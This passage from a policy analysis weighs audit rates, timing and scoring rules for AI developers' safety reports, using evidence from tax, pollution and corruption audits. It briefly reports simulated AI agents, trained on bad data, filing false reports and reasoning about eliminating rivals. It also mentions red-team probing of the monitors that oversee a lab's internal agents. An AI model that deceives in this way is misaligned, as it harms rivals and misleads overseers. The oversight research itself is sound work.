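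Outside information also lets the monitor learn while it isn't looking, if whistleblowers or victims sometimes expose violations it missed. Past data can then be useful even to a myopic monitor, because its suspicion may fall far enough that not looking is clearly the better choice. Users and independent researchers who test released models could expose violations by AI developers in this way.

#### New model generations

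A developer's incentives may well change with a new generation of models. The gain from a false "safe" report may rise sharply if the model is far ahead of its rivals, and tests may reveal dangerous abilities that earlier models never had. A developer that honestly reported that its weak models were harmless has not yet shown whether it will report honestly when doing so would delay its most valuable product.

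The auditor can allow for this by discounting the old record. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that the new generation has changed the developer's incentives so much that earlier audits no longer count. A reputation of 0.87 after five clean audits then falls to 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.50, or 0.76, the level it had reached after three. If the auditor tapers, it should raise its audit rate to match the lower reputation. It should also recalculate the gain from lying. This discount does not account for what the developer has meanwhile learned about the auditor's tests.

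### Why pass rates are easy to game

An auditor that checks many small claims might summarise a developer's record as the share of audits it passed. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, show how a dishonest party can exploit a score of this type. They simulated AI agents that compete with each other and can report rivals for breaking rules. A checker verifies some of the reports, and each agent has a reliability score:

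(2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports).

An agent's reputation score starts at about 0.67. The agent can then "launder" its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its score settles at about 0.33 no matter how many false reports it files.

Counting each false report three times lowers an agent's score but doesn't stop it from making up for false reports with true ones. If half of its reports are false, its score settles at 0.25. Ye and Steinhardt therefore make each false report count more than the one before. The first counts three times, the second six, the third nine, and so on, so true reports can no longer make up for the false ones.

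The table applies these rules to an AI developer's audits. The honest developer fails 5% of its audits because of false alarms.

| Scoring rule | Dishonest: 10 passes, 10 failures | Dishonest: 50 passes, 50 failures | Honest: 95 passes, 5 failures | Honest: 950 passes, 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure counts once | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Every failure counts three times | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
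| Each failure counts more than the last | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The escalating rule stops the dishonest developer, but over many audits it also ruins an honest one. Confirming every failure with a second, independent audit would largely solve this. The false-alarm rate would then be 0.25%, so an honest developer would fail only two or three of 1,000 audits and still score about 0.98.

In Ye and Steinhardt's 15-round simulations, the escalating rule beat the simple one in 10 of 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, and ranked first or second among five methods in 11. The scores measured the reliability of agents that accuse others, so the experiments don't directly test how well such a score would work for developers' reports about themselves.

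A developer can also hide an important false claim among trivial true ones. Suppose a system card makes 20 claims and the developer falsifies only the one about biological weapons. If the auditor picks claims at random, an honest developer passes 95% of audits and the dishonest one passes 91%. The auditor would need about 250 audits to tell them apart with a 5% risk of suspecting the honest developer and an 80% chance of catching the dishonest one. Keeping a separate record for claims about the most dangerous capabilities avoids this problem, because true claims about a model's arithmetic can't make up for a false one about weapons.

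Scores that include complaints from rivals are also vulnerable to false complaints. In two of the three simulated environments, models that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on unrelated bad advice or insecure code filed mostly false reports, and some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors. An auditor can treat a rival's complaint as a reason to investigate, but should change a developer's score only after checking the complaint.

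## Fixed dates, random dates and audits tied to releases

An audit rate fixes how many reports an auditor checks on average, but leaves open when the audits take place. If the fictional developer releases four models a year, a rate of 25% amounts to one audit a year. The auditor can time that audit in several ways:

- **Periodic.** The audit falls on a date that both sides know, such as the first Monday in December.
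- **Random.** The audit can come at any time, without warning.
- **Release-triggered.** A new model and its report set off an audit, or a draw that decides whether there will be one.
- **Incident-triggered.** The auditor comes after a visible failure, such as a security breach.
- **Continuous.** Auditors or their software watch the developer all year round.

The rates so far were calculated for an auditor that decides at random after each release whether to audit the report. An auditor that comes every December can keep the same 25% rate by picking one of the year's four reports at random on arrival.

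The drawback is delay, which weakens the penalty and leaves the public relying on a false report for longer. With a discount factor of 0.9 per release, a penalty three releases away weighs only 73% as much as one today, so deterring a lie in the year's first report takes an audit rate of 34%, and covering all four reports takes about 1.2 audits a year instead of one. But a known date reduces deterrence fairly little if the developer can't predict which reports the auditor will open and can't tamper with the records beforehand.

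### Informing the public or deterring misconduct

A known audit date does more harm when the audit measures something the developer can improve in time for it, such as security. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) modelled a firm whose quality is either high or low. The firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely, but quality can change at any time. An inspection reveals the current quality to everyone. Between inspections, the firm earns money in proportion to its reputation, meaning the probability the public assigns to its quality being high. The regulator commits to an inspection schedule that keeps the firm at full effort.

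The best schedule depends on what the regulator wants from inspections. If it mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals. If it mainly wants to motivate the firm, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. If both matter, it should leave each firm uninspected for a fixed period after an inspection. When that period ends, it should inspect some firms immediately and the others at random.

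Random timing motivates better because effort only pays off at the next inspection. Let k be the yearly cost of effort, λ the speed at which quality responds to it, and r the yearly discount rate. If the next inspection is t years away, effort is worth its cost when

λ/(r + λ) × e^(−(r + λ)t) ≥ k.

Suppose a perfect reputation earns the firm $1m a year and effort costs $0.45m a year, with λ at 0.9 and r at 0.1. Effort is then worth its cost only if the next inspection is less than about eight months away. A firm that expects an inspection every December will slack until roughly April and then start working. To keep it working all year, the regulator would have to inspect about every eight months, or about 1.4 times a year. One random inspection a year is enough, because the firm can never be sure the next one is far off.

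Random inspections are a less efficient source of information than inspections at fixed intervals, which avoid very short and very long gaps. If random inspections average one a year, there is an 8% chance that the next comes within a month of the last, when the public already knows the answer, and a 14% chance that more than two years pass without one.

Varas and colleagues see the same split in practice. Hygiene inspectors usually visit restaurants unannounced, because restaurants could clean up for a scheduled visit. US aviation rules require some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, to find hazards before they cause a disaster. Varas and colleagues also expect other punishments, such as fines, to strengthen the case for fixed dates, since a firm that already has reason to behave needs less incentive from the schedule.

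### When an audit can uncover the past

In that model, a firm that slacked in spring and recovered by December passes its inspection. But a false report stays false, so next year's audit can still expose it if the test logs survive. When audits can uncover past misconduct, random timing is not automatically better than fixed dates.

A developer might earn money for as long as a project lasts and face an auditor that ends the project if it finds any past misconduct. The project can also end in a breakthrough from honest work or a public failure from misconduct. Which audit timing deters misconduct at lower cost depends on which of these two endings tends to come sooner.

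If honest work brings breakthroughs faster than misconduct brings failures, misconduct makes the project last longer. For example, a start-up that diverts its investors' money will still be running when a late audit comes, while an honest one may have finished and no longer need an audit. Fixed dates are cheaper in this case.

If misconduct makes failures happen sooner, it shortens the project. A developer that neglects its security may suffer a disaster before a distant audit date, so a distant audit adds little deterrence. The auditor needs to threaten an early audit and keep that threat constant, or the developer would behave only until the danger had passed. Random audits therefore cost less than fixed ones in this case. If failures are equally frequent with and without misconduct, both kinds of schedule cost the same.

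The difference in cost can be substantial. Suppose honest work is worth half as much to the developer as unaudited misconduct. If honest projects end at twice the rate of dishonest ones, with the discount rate added to both rates, random audits cost 50% more than fixed ones. If honest projects end at half the rate, fixed audits cost about 21% more than random ones.

Safety reporting mostly resembles the second case, since an unsafe model passed off as safe may fail in public. A false claim about progress towards a breakthrough is closer to the first. Audit timing should also depend on how quickly evidence of misconduct appears and disappears. If misconduct leaves traces only gradually, a second audit a week after a clean one is unlikely to find anything new, so the auditor should space out its visits. If a return to good conduct quickly erases the traces, the developer can clean up before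 a known date, so unannounced audits become valuable again.

### When the developer can hide the evidence

Some companies work hard to hide their violations. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) gives the example of Volkswagen. When its executives found that a new engine would break US emission rules, they had software developed to evade the tests instead of paying for better equipment.

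In their model, a problem arises at a random moment and only the company knows about it. The company can report the problem, repair it quietly or pay to conceal it. The auditor can offer to cover part of the repair costs if the company comes forward. When concealment always works, the auditor's best policy is a cycle:

1. After a clean audit, the auditor stays away for a fixed period. A company that reports a problem pays only a small share of the repairs.
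2. The company's share rises over time until it equals the cost of concealment. It can't usefully rise any further, because the company would then conceal the problem instead.
3. From this point the auditor may come at any moment, with a constant chance. If it finds nothing, the cycle starts again.

Suppose repairs cost the fictional developer $20m and concealment costs $8m. Its share of the repair cost might start at $3m and reach $8m after six months. Early in the cycle, the developer reports a problem at once because waiting would increase its share. Once the share stops rising, the risk of an audit gives the developer a reason not to wait.

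Fixed dates are again the best choice when concealment is expensive and sometimes fails, and the company can't afford the whole repair. The audit then takes place as soon as the company's share of the repair cost reaches the most it can pay. Wang and colleagues also found that as concealment becomes less effective, the auditor should at first audit more often and then less often. This is probably because audits are hardly worth doing when companies can hide almost everything, and a few are enough when they can hide very little.

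A lower penalty for early disclosure has a similar effect to cost-sharing, which would be an odd subsidy for a large AI company. The US Environmental Protection Agency already reduces penalties for companies that report their own hazardous incidents.

*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) shows that when inspections can always verify whether a firm complies, a regulator gets the most compliance by inspecting regularly at fixed dates. It suspends inspections while a firm admits that it is breaking the rules. An AI auditor that does not check reports of "unsafe" follows the same logic, since an admission does not need verification.

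### Cleaner air every sixth day

The United States has in effect tested predictable monitoring for decades. Many of its air-quality stations measure particulate pollution only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the calendar before the year begins. If a county's readings are too high, its factories face stricter rules and its government can lose highway funding.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to check pollution on the other five days. The satellite passed over every morning at about 10:30 and measured how much particles in the air blocked sunlight, in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres. Near stations on the one-in-six schedule, pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The other five days did not differ significantly from one another.

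The incentive to look clean is one of the few things that change every sixth day, and further checks support it as the explanation for the gap. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared after a station on the one-in-six schedule closed. The gap was almost zero when a county's air had recently been good, but more than 7% when its pollution had been close to the legal limit. Local governments may have contributed to the gap. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue an air-quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on a monitored day.

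The stations' readings were accurate but misled regulators because the monitored days were not typical, much as a developer can mislead readers with a real score from an unusually good run. The small average gap also understates the problem, since the gap was largest where it could change the legal result. If ground readings fell by 7%, a county with a true annual average of 16 micrograms per cubic metre would report 14.9, just under the limit of 15. Daily monitoring would close the gap, but it costs about $41,000 per station each year instead of $21,000. A random one-in-six schedule is another remedy, though the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of a random one.

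More frequent inspections can increase evasion when the schedule is predictable. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field experiment on the illegal sale of hake, a fish, in which inspectors visited markets often or rarely, on a predictable or unpredictable schedule. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination, because frequent visits gave them more chances to learn the schedule.

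### What repeated tests teach the developer

A developer can also learn the content of the tests. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer trains for those tasks and neglects the rest. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private collection, the developer has a reason to train broadly, because any task it can think of might come up. But each round of scoring reveals a few more of the evaluator's tasks.

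Suppose the evaluator scores k tasks in each of t rounds. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society from the developer's narrower training is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N),

where N is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest gap in score between two models on any task. The fraction is the weight that the developer gives to the tasks it has seen. The remaining weight stays on its original beliefs, which the theorem assumes were a correct picture of what society needs.

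With 400 possible tasks, 10 tasks a round and scores between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.10 after one round, 0.36 after four and 0.92 after twelve. The loss can't exceed B, which is 1 here, so the bound is uninformative from the 14th round on, or from the fourth with 40 tasks a round. The proof is looser than necessary, because a factor of 2B is enough. Using that factor halves the bound and keeps it informative until the developer has seen 400 tasks.

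The formula also assumes that the developer changes its mind slowly, giving its original beliefs as much weight as N observed tasks. If it gave them the weight of only 40 tasks, the evaluator's past choices would count as much as those original beliefs after four rounds of 10 tasks. An evaluator can slow this learning by using fewer tasks, but that makes its scores less reliable. For a model that passes half of the tasks, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 tasks and 8 points with 40.

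Replacing old tasks with new ones of the same kind stops a developer from memorising answers, but it doesn't hide which kinds of task the evaluator prefers. To hide that, the evaluator has to find areas it has neglected, for example through users' complaints, and shift the mix of tasks towards them. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with tasks based on a public benchmark. When the mix stayed the same, the loss kept growing. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of the mix in each round, the loss peaked and then fell. Real evaluators may be slower, since HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

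The discussion above concerns training to the test, where the published score is true. A developer that wants to misreport learns from repeated audits which claims the auditor checks and which records it asks for. If that knowledge lowers the detection rate in the running example from 0.8 to 0.6, the required audit rate rises from 25% to 33%. New test questions don't fix this, so the auditor has to vary the claims and records it examines.

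### Audits set off by releases and incidents

Auditing after incidents can direct audits towards false reports. Suppose a false "safe" report leads to a visible incident 10% of the time and an honest one 1% of the time, and the auditor investigates every incident. To audit 25% of false reports overall, the auditor then needs to check only about 17% of the other reports, chosen at random. Honest reports are audited about 17.5% of the time, instead of 25% if all audits were random. If developers hide half of their incidents, the auditor has to raise the random rate to about 21%.

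That weakness applies to most triggers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists possible triggers, such as a large gain in a model's abilities, new tools for internal AI agents or the failure of a safety control. Many of these are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on the developer to report them. A public release is much harder to hide, but a release trigger misses models that a developer uses only internally. The developer may also be able to present a major update as a minor one.

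Audits that happen only when the developer agrees to them give the weakest protection, because a developer may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects good results. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, was a one-off audit that depended on Anthropic's agreement. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found previously unknown weaknesses. The pilot was useful, but a single visit gives the company no reason to expect a check on its next report.

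Surprise visits are standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene. They are awkward to arrange at an AI company because evaluators may need security vetting, company laptops and someone to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues add that surprise is less useful when the developer can't easily manipulate what the auditor is inspecting. Vetting a team of evaluators at the start of the year would remove some of the delay in arranging a visit.

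### Schedules proposed for frontier developers

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) compares audit schedules for teams that report to a company's own board. Their findings go out of date, as those of outside auditors do. Across industries, internal auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year. Major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits.

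The table compares their suggestions with those of Brundage and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues.

| What the auditor examines | Gomez and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who approves a release | Every year | Every year or half-year | Outside the paper's main scope |
| Models and training | Every half-year or quarter for the highest risks | At major events, such as training runs and releases | Continuously, with a public report at least every quarter |
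| Fast-changing technical systems | Continuously, with automated tools | Continuously, with automated tools | Continuously, by evaluators inside the company |
| Incidents | A special review lasting 6 to 8 weeks | A review after each serious incident | A targeted investigation |

The proposals differ most on whether periodic audits are enough. Gomez and colleagues treat the annual audit as a baseline and warn that frequent audits take engineers and safety staff away from their work. They would reserve quarterly audits for the most dangerous areas or the aftermath of a serious incident. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits only until evaluators can be stationed on site permanently, as inspectors are at American nuclear plants, which each have at least two. They also suggest that evaluators who work elsewhere review the findings, because long stays can make on-site evaluators too friendly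 with their hosts.

Money also limits the choice. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit lasting from several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one lasting several months costs $1m or more, and continuous access costs several million dollars a year. One audit in the running example costs $2m, which would buy three to six basic audits or at most two deeper ones at these prices. Some laws already limit the choice by requiring an audit every year.

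None of the three proposals makes surprise visits a central recommendation. This gap matters less for misreporting after the fact, because an auditor who comes on a fixed date can still choose claims and logs at random on arrival. Permanent evaluators also need random selection, since a handful of people can't read everything a large developer produces.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when a system changes, but nobody has yet agreed how large the change must be. A strict rule could suspend a certificate after every routine update, but a developer could get around a loose one by changing a model in steps too small to trigger a review. Automated monitoring could catch some changes the developer doesn't announce, provided the auditor controls the monitoring software.

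## What repeated audits did to honesty in tax, pollution and public spending

No published field study appears to measure whether more frequent audits make AI developers more honest, and the records needed for one are poor. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting on outside audits varies between developers and even between audits of the same developer, and that system cards often mention evaluators without explaining their methods. Without knowing which claims an auditor checked, a researcher can't calculate the audit rate.

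Researchers could still run a study in which auditors tell developers that they will check some randomly chosen claims more often than others. The researchers could later check all the claims, with no penalty attached, to find out which were true. If the higher audit rate cut the share of false claims from 10% to 5%, they would need about 860 claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six developers that each release a model every 110 days, with 20 claims per system card, would publish that many in a little over two years. The study would take longer if the false claims came mostly from one or two companies.

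For now, the closest evidence comes from tax offices, which have audited tens of thousands of people at random, and from regulators of public spending and pollution.

### What a tax audit changes

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Both past audits and threatening letters led people to report more income, which supports Becker's prediction that a higher perceived risk deters offences. The past audits raised only the income that people reported themselves, with no effect on income that third parties, such as employers, had also reported to the tax office.

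That difference fits the honesty condition, in which detection matters as much as audit frequency. Danish taxpayers did not report 14.9% of their self-employment income, but only 1.1% of their employment income, which the tax office can check automatically. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) gives the British figures as 26.1% and 3.5%.

The Danish study covers only one year after the audit, whereas Advani and colleagues followed British taxpayers for up to eight. The tax authority, HMRC, selected about 53,000 tax returns at random between the 1998/99 and 2008/09 tax years and audited roughly two-thirds of them. It did not tell taxpayers that the selection was random. The researchers compared the selected taxpayers with others whom HMRC could have selected but did not.

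The average audit recovered about £830 in unpaid tax. Over the next five years, the average audited taxpayer also reported £1,230 more tax than the comparison group, about 1.5 times the amount recovered directly. An auditor that counted only the misreporting it uncovered would therefore miss more than half of the benefit. The effect on later reporting peaked two years after the audited year, partly because many people had filed their next return before the audit began, and was close to zero by the eighth year.

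The single-report formula predicts much more cheating than HMRC found. The maximum penalty equals the unpaid tax, so someone who evades £1,000 would owe at most £2,000 if an audit exposed it. Even if every audit detected evasion, deterring that person would take an audit rate of 50%. HMRC audited less than 3% of these taxpayers a year, yet 64% of its random audits found no underpayment. Incentives explain some of this gap, because HMRC aims most of its audits at suspicious returns and third-party records make some lies pointless. But the result also supports models in which some people report honestly even when they would gain by lying.

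American results are similar. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) covers four waves of random audits, each of about 15,000 taxpayers, for the tax years 2006 to 2009. An audit raised reported taxable income by about $1,110 a year, or 2.7%, and the effect was about as large six years later. This estimate excludes the 2007 wave, which had no significant effect on its own. The differences between waves disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strict the audits were. This suggests that stricter audits deter more misreporting, although auditors may also be stricter with taxpayers who behave suspiciously.

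The effect on sole traders, whose income is hard to check, faded much sooner. They reported over $1,000 more business income in each of the first two years, but the effect was no longer significant by the fourth. In the fifth and sixth years they reported less than comparable unaudited traders. The published version, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), adds that audits had less effect on sophisticated taxpayers, the group large AI developers most resemble.

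### Why some people cheat more after an audit

In laboratory tax games, a kind of repeated inspection game, students often cheat more right after an audit. DeBacker and colleagues describe several such experiments. In one by Maciejovsky and colleagues (2007), evasion rose after an audit and then gradually returned to its earlier level.

Economists call this the *bomb-crater effect*, after soldiers in the First World War who hid in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. On this explanation, people cheat after an audit because they think another is unlikely soon. A rival explanation, *loss repair*, is that they want to win back what the audit cost them. Kastlunger and colleagues (2009) attributed the effect in their experiment mostly to misjudging the audit risk. But Choo and colleagues (2013) found no such effect in laboratory experiments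 with taxpayers instead of students.

Advani and colleagues found no bomb-crater effect in the British data either. They compared several explanations for how people respond to an audit:

| Explanation | Prediction | British result |
|---|---|---|
| People think another audit is unlikely | Reported tax falls at first, then recovers | It rose |
| People want to recover their losses | Reported tax falls | It rose |
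| People expect a higher penalty than before | A permanent rise | The rise faded |
| People expect closer checks than before | A rise that fades equally fast for all kinds of income | Different kinds faded at different speeds |
| The tax office now knows what they earn | A rise only among people whose audits found errors, fading fastest for unstable income | Both parts fit |

The effect on self-employment and dividend income had almost disappeared three years after its peak. For pension income, which barely changes from year to year, about 80% of the effect remained after six years. A pensioner can't easily hide a pension that an auditor has already seen, but a sole trader can plausibly claim to have had a bad year. Individual estimates were noisy, so the researchers also compared pairs of income sources for the same people. The effect faded faster for the less stable source in eight of the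 ten pairs, which would happen by chance about 5.5% of the time.

Four years later, people whose audits had found errors were still 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report higher tax. This held whether or not they had paid a penalty, which is hard to explain by fear of punishment alone. The finding also means an audit that misses a false report will probably do little to make later reports more honest.

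Advani and colleagues compared people who had passed an audit with people who would pass one later, and found that passing did not change their behaviour. An earlier British study by Gemmell and Ratto (2012) had found that people who passed became less honest, but it compared them with a general group that included people who would have failed an audit.

The later result suggests that passing an audit doesn't in itself encourage people to cheat. But HMRC did not base future audit rates on past results, so the study can't show what happens when an auditor reduces its checks as a reward for a good record. The study also measured only what people reported, not whether their reports were accurate, because HMRC audited too few of them a second time.

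### When companies expect auditors to take turns

Companies may respond to an audit differently from individuals. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) used tax records and financial statements to show that American corporations avoided tax gradually more aggressively for a few years after an audit, then sharply less aggressively. This pattern fits the explanation that companies estimate when their next audit is due. It supports the prediction that strategic developers lie when they expect few audits, and it contradicts the idea that one audit will improve a company's behaviour for years.

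By contrast, Bayes Business School's *Tax audits cast a lingering chill over targeted firms, study suggests* reports that firms complied more during an audit and in the first year after it, and that the effect was still visible in the third year. Tax aggressiveness is also an imperfect measure of dishonesty, because companies can reduce their tax bills legally.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Boo! Does Merely Mentioning an Audit Increase Taxpayer Compliance?* describes research on audit threats that undermines the idea that companies simply weigh penalties against gains. If that idea is wrong, an auditor can't rely on a precise break-even audit rate and should set the actual rate somewhat higher.

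The evidence on companies is therefore mixed, but an AI auditor can guard against the bad outcome by drawing at random from all developers every time, which requires no extra audits. Suppose four developers each release a model every quarter, and the auditor checks one release a quarter. If it works through the developers in random order, the one audited in the first quarter knows that it is safe for the rest of the year and can tell a $20m lie at no immediate risk. The bomb-crater belief that students held by mistake would then be correct. If the auditor draws from all four every quarter, each developer always has a 25% chance of being audited.

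### Past audits and higher audit risk in Brazil

Brazil's federal government audits how randomly selected municipalities spend federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The sample was 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*.

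The fall in corruption contradicts the bomb-crater prediction, and the rise in legal action is consistent with the theory that exposure deters corruption when it has consequences. But a fall of 8% is small. If corruption had affected 30% of a municipality's spending, it would still affect about 28%.

Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, come closer to testing audit frequency itself. In a randomised experiment, some Brazilian municipalities temporarily faced an annual audit risk about 20 percentage points higher than others. The share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points.

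These results support the prediction that a higher audit rate leads to less misconduct. The experiment tested only one increase, so it doesn't show whether behaviour changes suddenly at a break-even rate, as it would if all officials had the same amount to gain. It also doesn't show how long the improvement would last once the risk of audit fell again.

The same increase in risk had no detectable effect on the quality of health services or on whether cash payments went to eligible people, possibly because more audits deter only what auditors can detect and someone will punish. Corrupt procurement can leave invoices and bids to inspect, but poor care in a clinic may break no clear rule. If so, more frequent audits of AI developers should do more to deter false test scores, which an auditor can check against the logs, than to improve weak safety work.

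Staff may also respond less than their leaders. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied how the same Brazilian audits affected officials who were not politicians. The only short-run improvement they found was in management practices. It lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities, even though the audits helped remove corrupt politicians from office and corrupt officials could face severe penalties. This contradicts models that treat an organisation as a single agent. An AI company's executives might fear that a lie will be exposed while the team that writes the system card carries on as before, so an auditor should find out who chose and approved a misleading result.

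### What escalating scrutiny did for air pollution

The Brazilian and tax studies mostly measure the effects of a single audit or a temporary change in risk. American air-pollution rules provide evidence on penalties that depend on a long record, because the EPA gives repeat offenders high fines and the "high priority violator" label.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated a model in which each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, given how the regulator will treat its record. The sample was 107,705 plants, according to Figueiredo's *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?* Using the model, Blundell and colleagues estimated that if penalties no longer depended on a plant's record, pollution damage would rise by 164% with total fines unchanged. Keeping the damage unchanged would require fines to rise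 by 519%.

An example shows how escalating fines can save so much. Suppose ten plants each have an accidental leak that will continue next year unless the plant spends $1m on repairs. If the first violation carries no fine and the second carries a fine of $1.2m, all ten plants make the repairs and none pays a fine. A flat fine of $1.2m per violation also leads all ten to make repairs, but they first pay a total of $12m for the accidents. If the flat fine were halved to $0.6m, paying it again would be cheaper than repairing the leak.

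The estimates support the theory that a regulator can deter more with the same penalties by treating firms according to their records, as in Harrington's watch group. They also suggest that companies care about the record itself, since Blundell and colleagues found that the high-priority designation was costly to most plants. But the EPA never tried the alternative, so the 164% and 519% figures come from a model and depend on how well it describes plants' decisions.

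For AI developers, escalation suits discrepancies that might be accidental, such as a changed test setting or a missing footnote. The first could lead to a correction and the next to closer audits, which also limits the harm from a first false alarm. But while a leak can be an accident, misreporting after the fact is a choice, so a proven lie should bring the full penalty at once. A small penalty for a first offence would do little to deter a first lie.

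### Showing that the audits really happen

Insurers also find it hard to commit to auditing. *The Role of Repetition and Observability in Deterring Insurance Fraud* (Krawczyk, 2009) uses a mathematical model to examine whether repetition could solve this problem. It provides a prediction but no evidence about how customers behave.

In the model, an insurer deals with a long series of customers, each of whom decides once whether to cheat. If customers can observe the insurer's past audit policy and the insurer is patient enough, it can deter all fraud. It keeps auditing because customers would start cheating if it stopped. But if it meets one customer at a time, and later customers see only whether it audited each earlier one, they can't tell whether it audited with the right probability. Repetition then gives the insurer no advantage over a single encounter.

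An insurer with many customers can avoid this by choosing claims at random and publishing how many it checked in each period. It takes the number of audits that would match the break-even rate, rounds it down and adds one, so the audit rate is always slightly above break-even. The table applies this rule to the running example, where the break-even rate is 25%.

| "Safe" reports per period | Audits the auditor must publish | Resulting audit rate |
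|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 100 | 26 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 251 | 25.1% |

An auditor with few developers therefore has to spend more to prove that it audits often enough. If 20 reports arrive evenly over a year, the auditor needs six audits if it publishes an annual total, but eight if it publishes quarterly totals. With an annual total, though, developers have to wait longer to learn whether the auditor has kept its promise.

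Krawczyk also considered customers who know of only a few cases, perhaps from friends or the news. Knowing about these cases reduces fraud but can't eliminate it, because the insurer could secretly audit less without most customers noticing. AI developers might hear about one another's audits in the same way. But they also deal with the same auditor repeatedly and remember how it treated them, whereas Krawczyk's customers appear only once.

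### How much of this applies to AI developers

The case for applying this evidence to AI depends on developers having the same incentive to misreport as taxpayers and mayors. All three can know facts that outsiders have to pay to check. In these studies, audits usually improved later behaviour, and a higher audit risk reduced misconduct that leaves records. It would be surprising if a believable increase in audits had no effect on AI developers' claims. But the effect could be much larger or smaller, because a few large companies face different conditions from millions of taxpayers.

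HMRC's random audits covered a tiny fraction of about 9 million people, so no taxpayer could affect the programme or learn much about it. There are few frontier AI developers, so each can watch the auditor's schedule, staff and budget, and can more easily notice a skipped audit. HMRC left about a third of its selected audits undone, largely for lack of resources, but the taxpayers involved never knew they had been selected. An AI auditor that announced an audit and then cancelled it would weaken the deterrent effect of its audits.

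The British results suggest that an audit deters misreporting only while what the auditor learned remains relevant. If that knowledge kept 70% of its value with each new model, only 24% would be left after four releases, a little over a year at the pace assumed above. If it kept 95% each time, 81% would be left. Knowledge of a particular model's scores probably loses value at closer to the faster rate, as knowledge of a sole trader's income does. Knowledge of how a developer stores its logs, counts failed runs and approves system cards may last longer, as knowledge of a pension does. An auditor should therefore recheck scores with almost every major model, but can examine slower-changing practices less often.

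AI auditors often have to judge whether two test results really conflict, whereas tax auditors usually have a legal definition of income and a bank account to inspect. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reviews attempts to use AI to check published research. In one case, organisers withdrew their claim that a paper's result was wrong after discovering that their check had compared running times in different units. The conclusions of another system, ArtifactCopilot, varied when it repeated the same audit. Audits should deter misreporting less when developers think the outcome depends partly on luck.

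In the same review, authors also confirmed real discrepancies and corrected their papers or code, a benefit that doesn't depend on punishment. In the British tax data, people whose errors had cost the government nothing that year also reported more tax after an audit. Audits may therefore make developers' reports more accurate by correcting honest mistakes, even where they do little to deter lies. A fall in false reports would not by itself show that developers had become more honest.

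**Bargaining power over access** is the strongest reason for caution. Taxpayers can't choose their auditor, and Brazil's federal government chooses municipalities by lot. Ferrali and Kim note that Brazil recruits its auditors on merit and sends them for only two weeks, which leaves local politicians little time to win them over. AI developers can still largely decide who examines them and what those people see. More frequent audits on a developer's own terms would be closer to the old system in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors, than to HMRC's random audits. The tax results are therefore a poor guide to what such audits would achieve.

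## What a false report costs under current AI laws and commitments

In the running example, an exposed lie costs the developer $100m. California's law for frontier developers, in force since January 2026, caps the fine at $1m per violation. No audit rate can make a fine that small deter a lie that gains the developer $20m, so deterrence requires the developer to have something else to lose.

### What developers must report

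California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of three similar state laws. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it later amended, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

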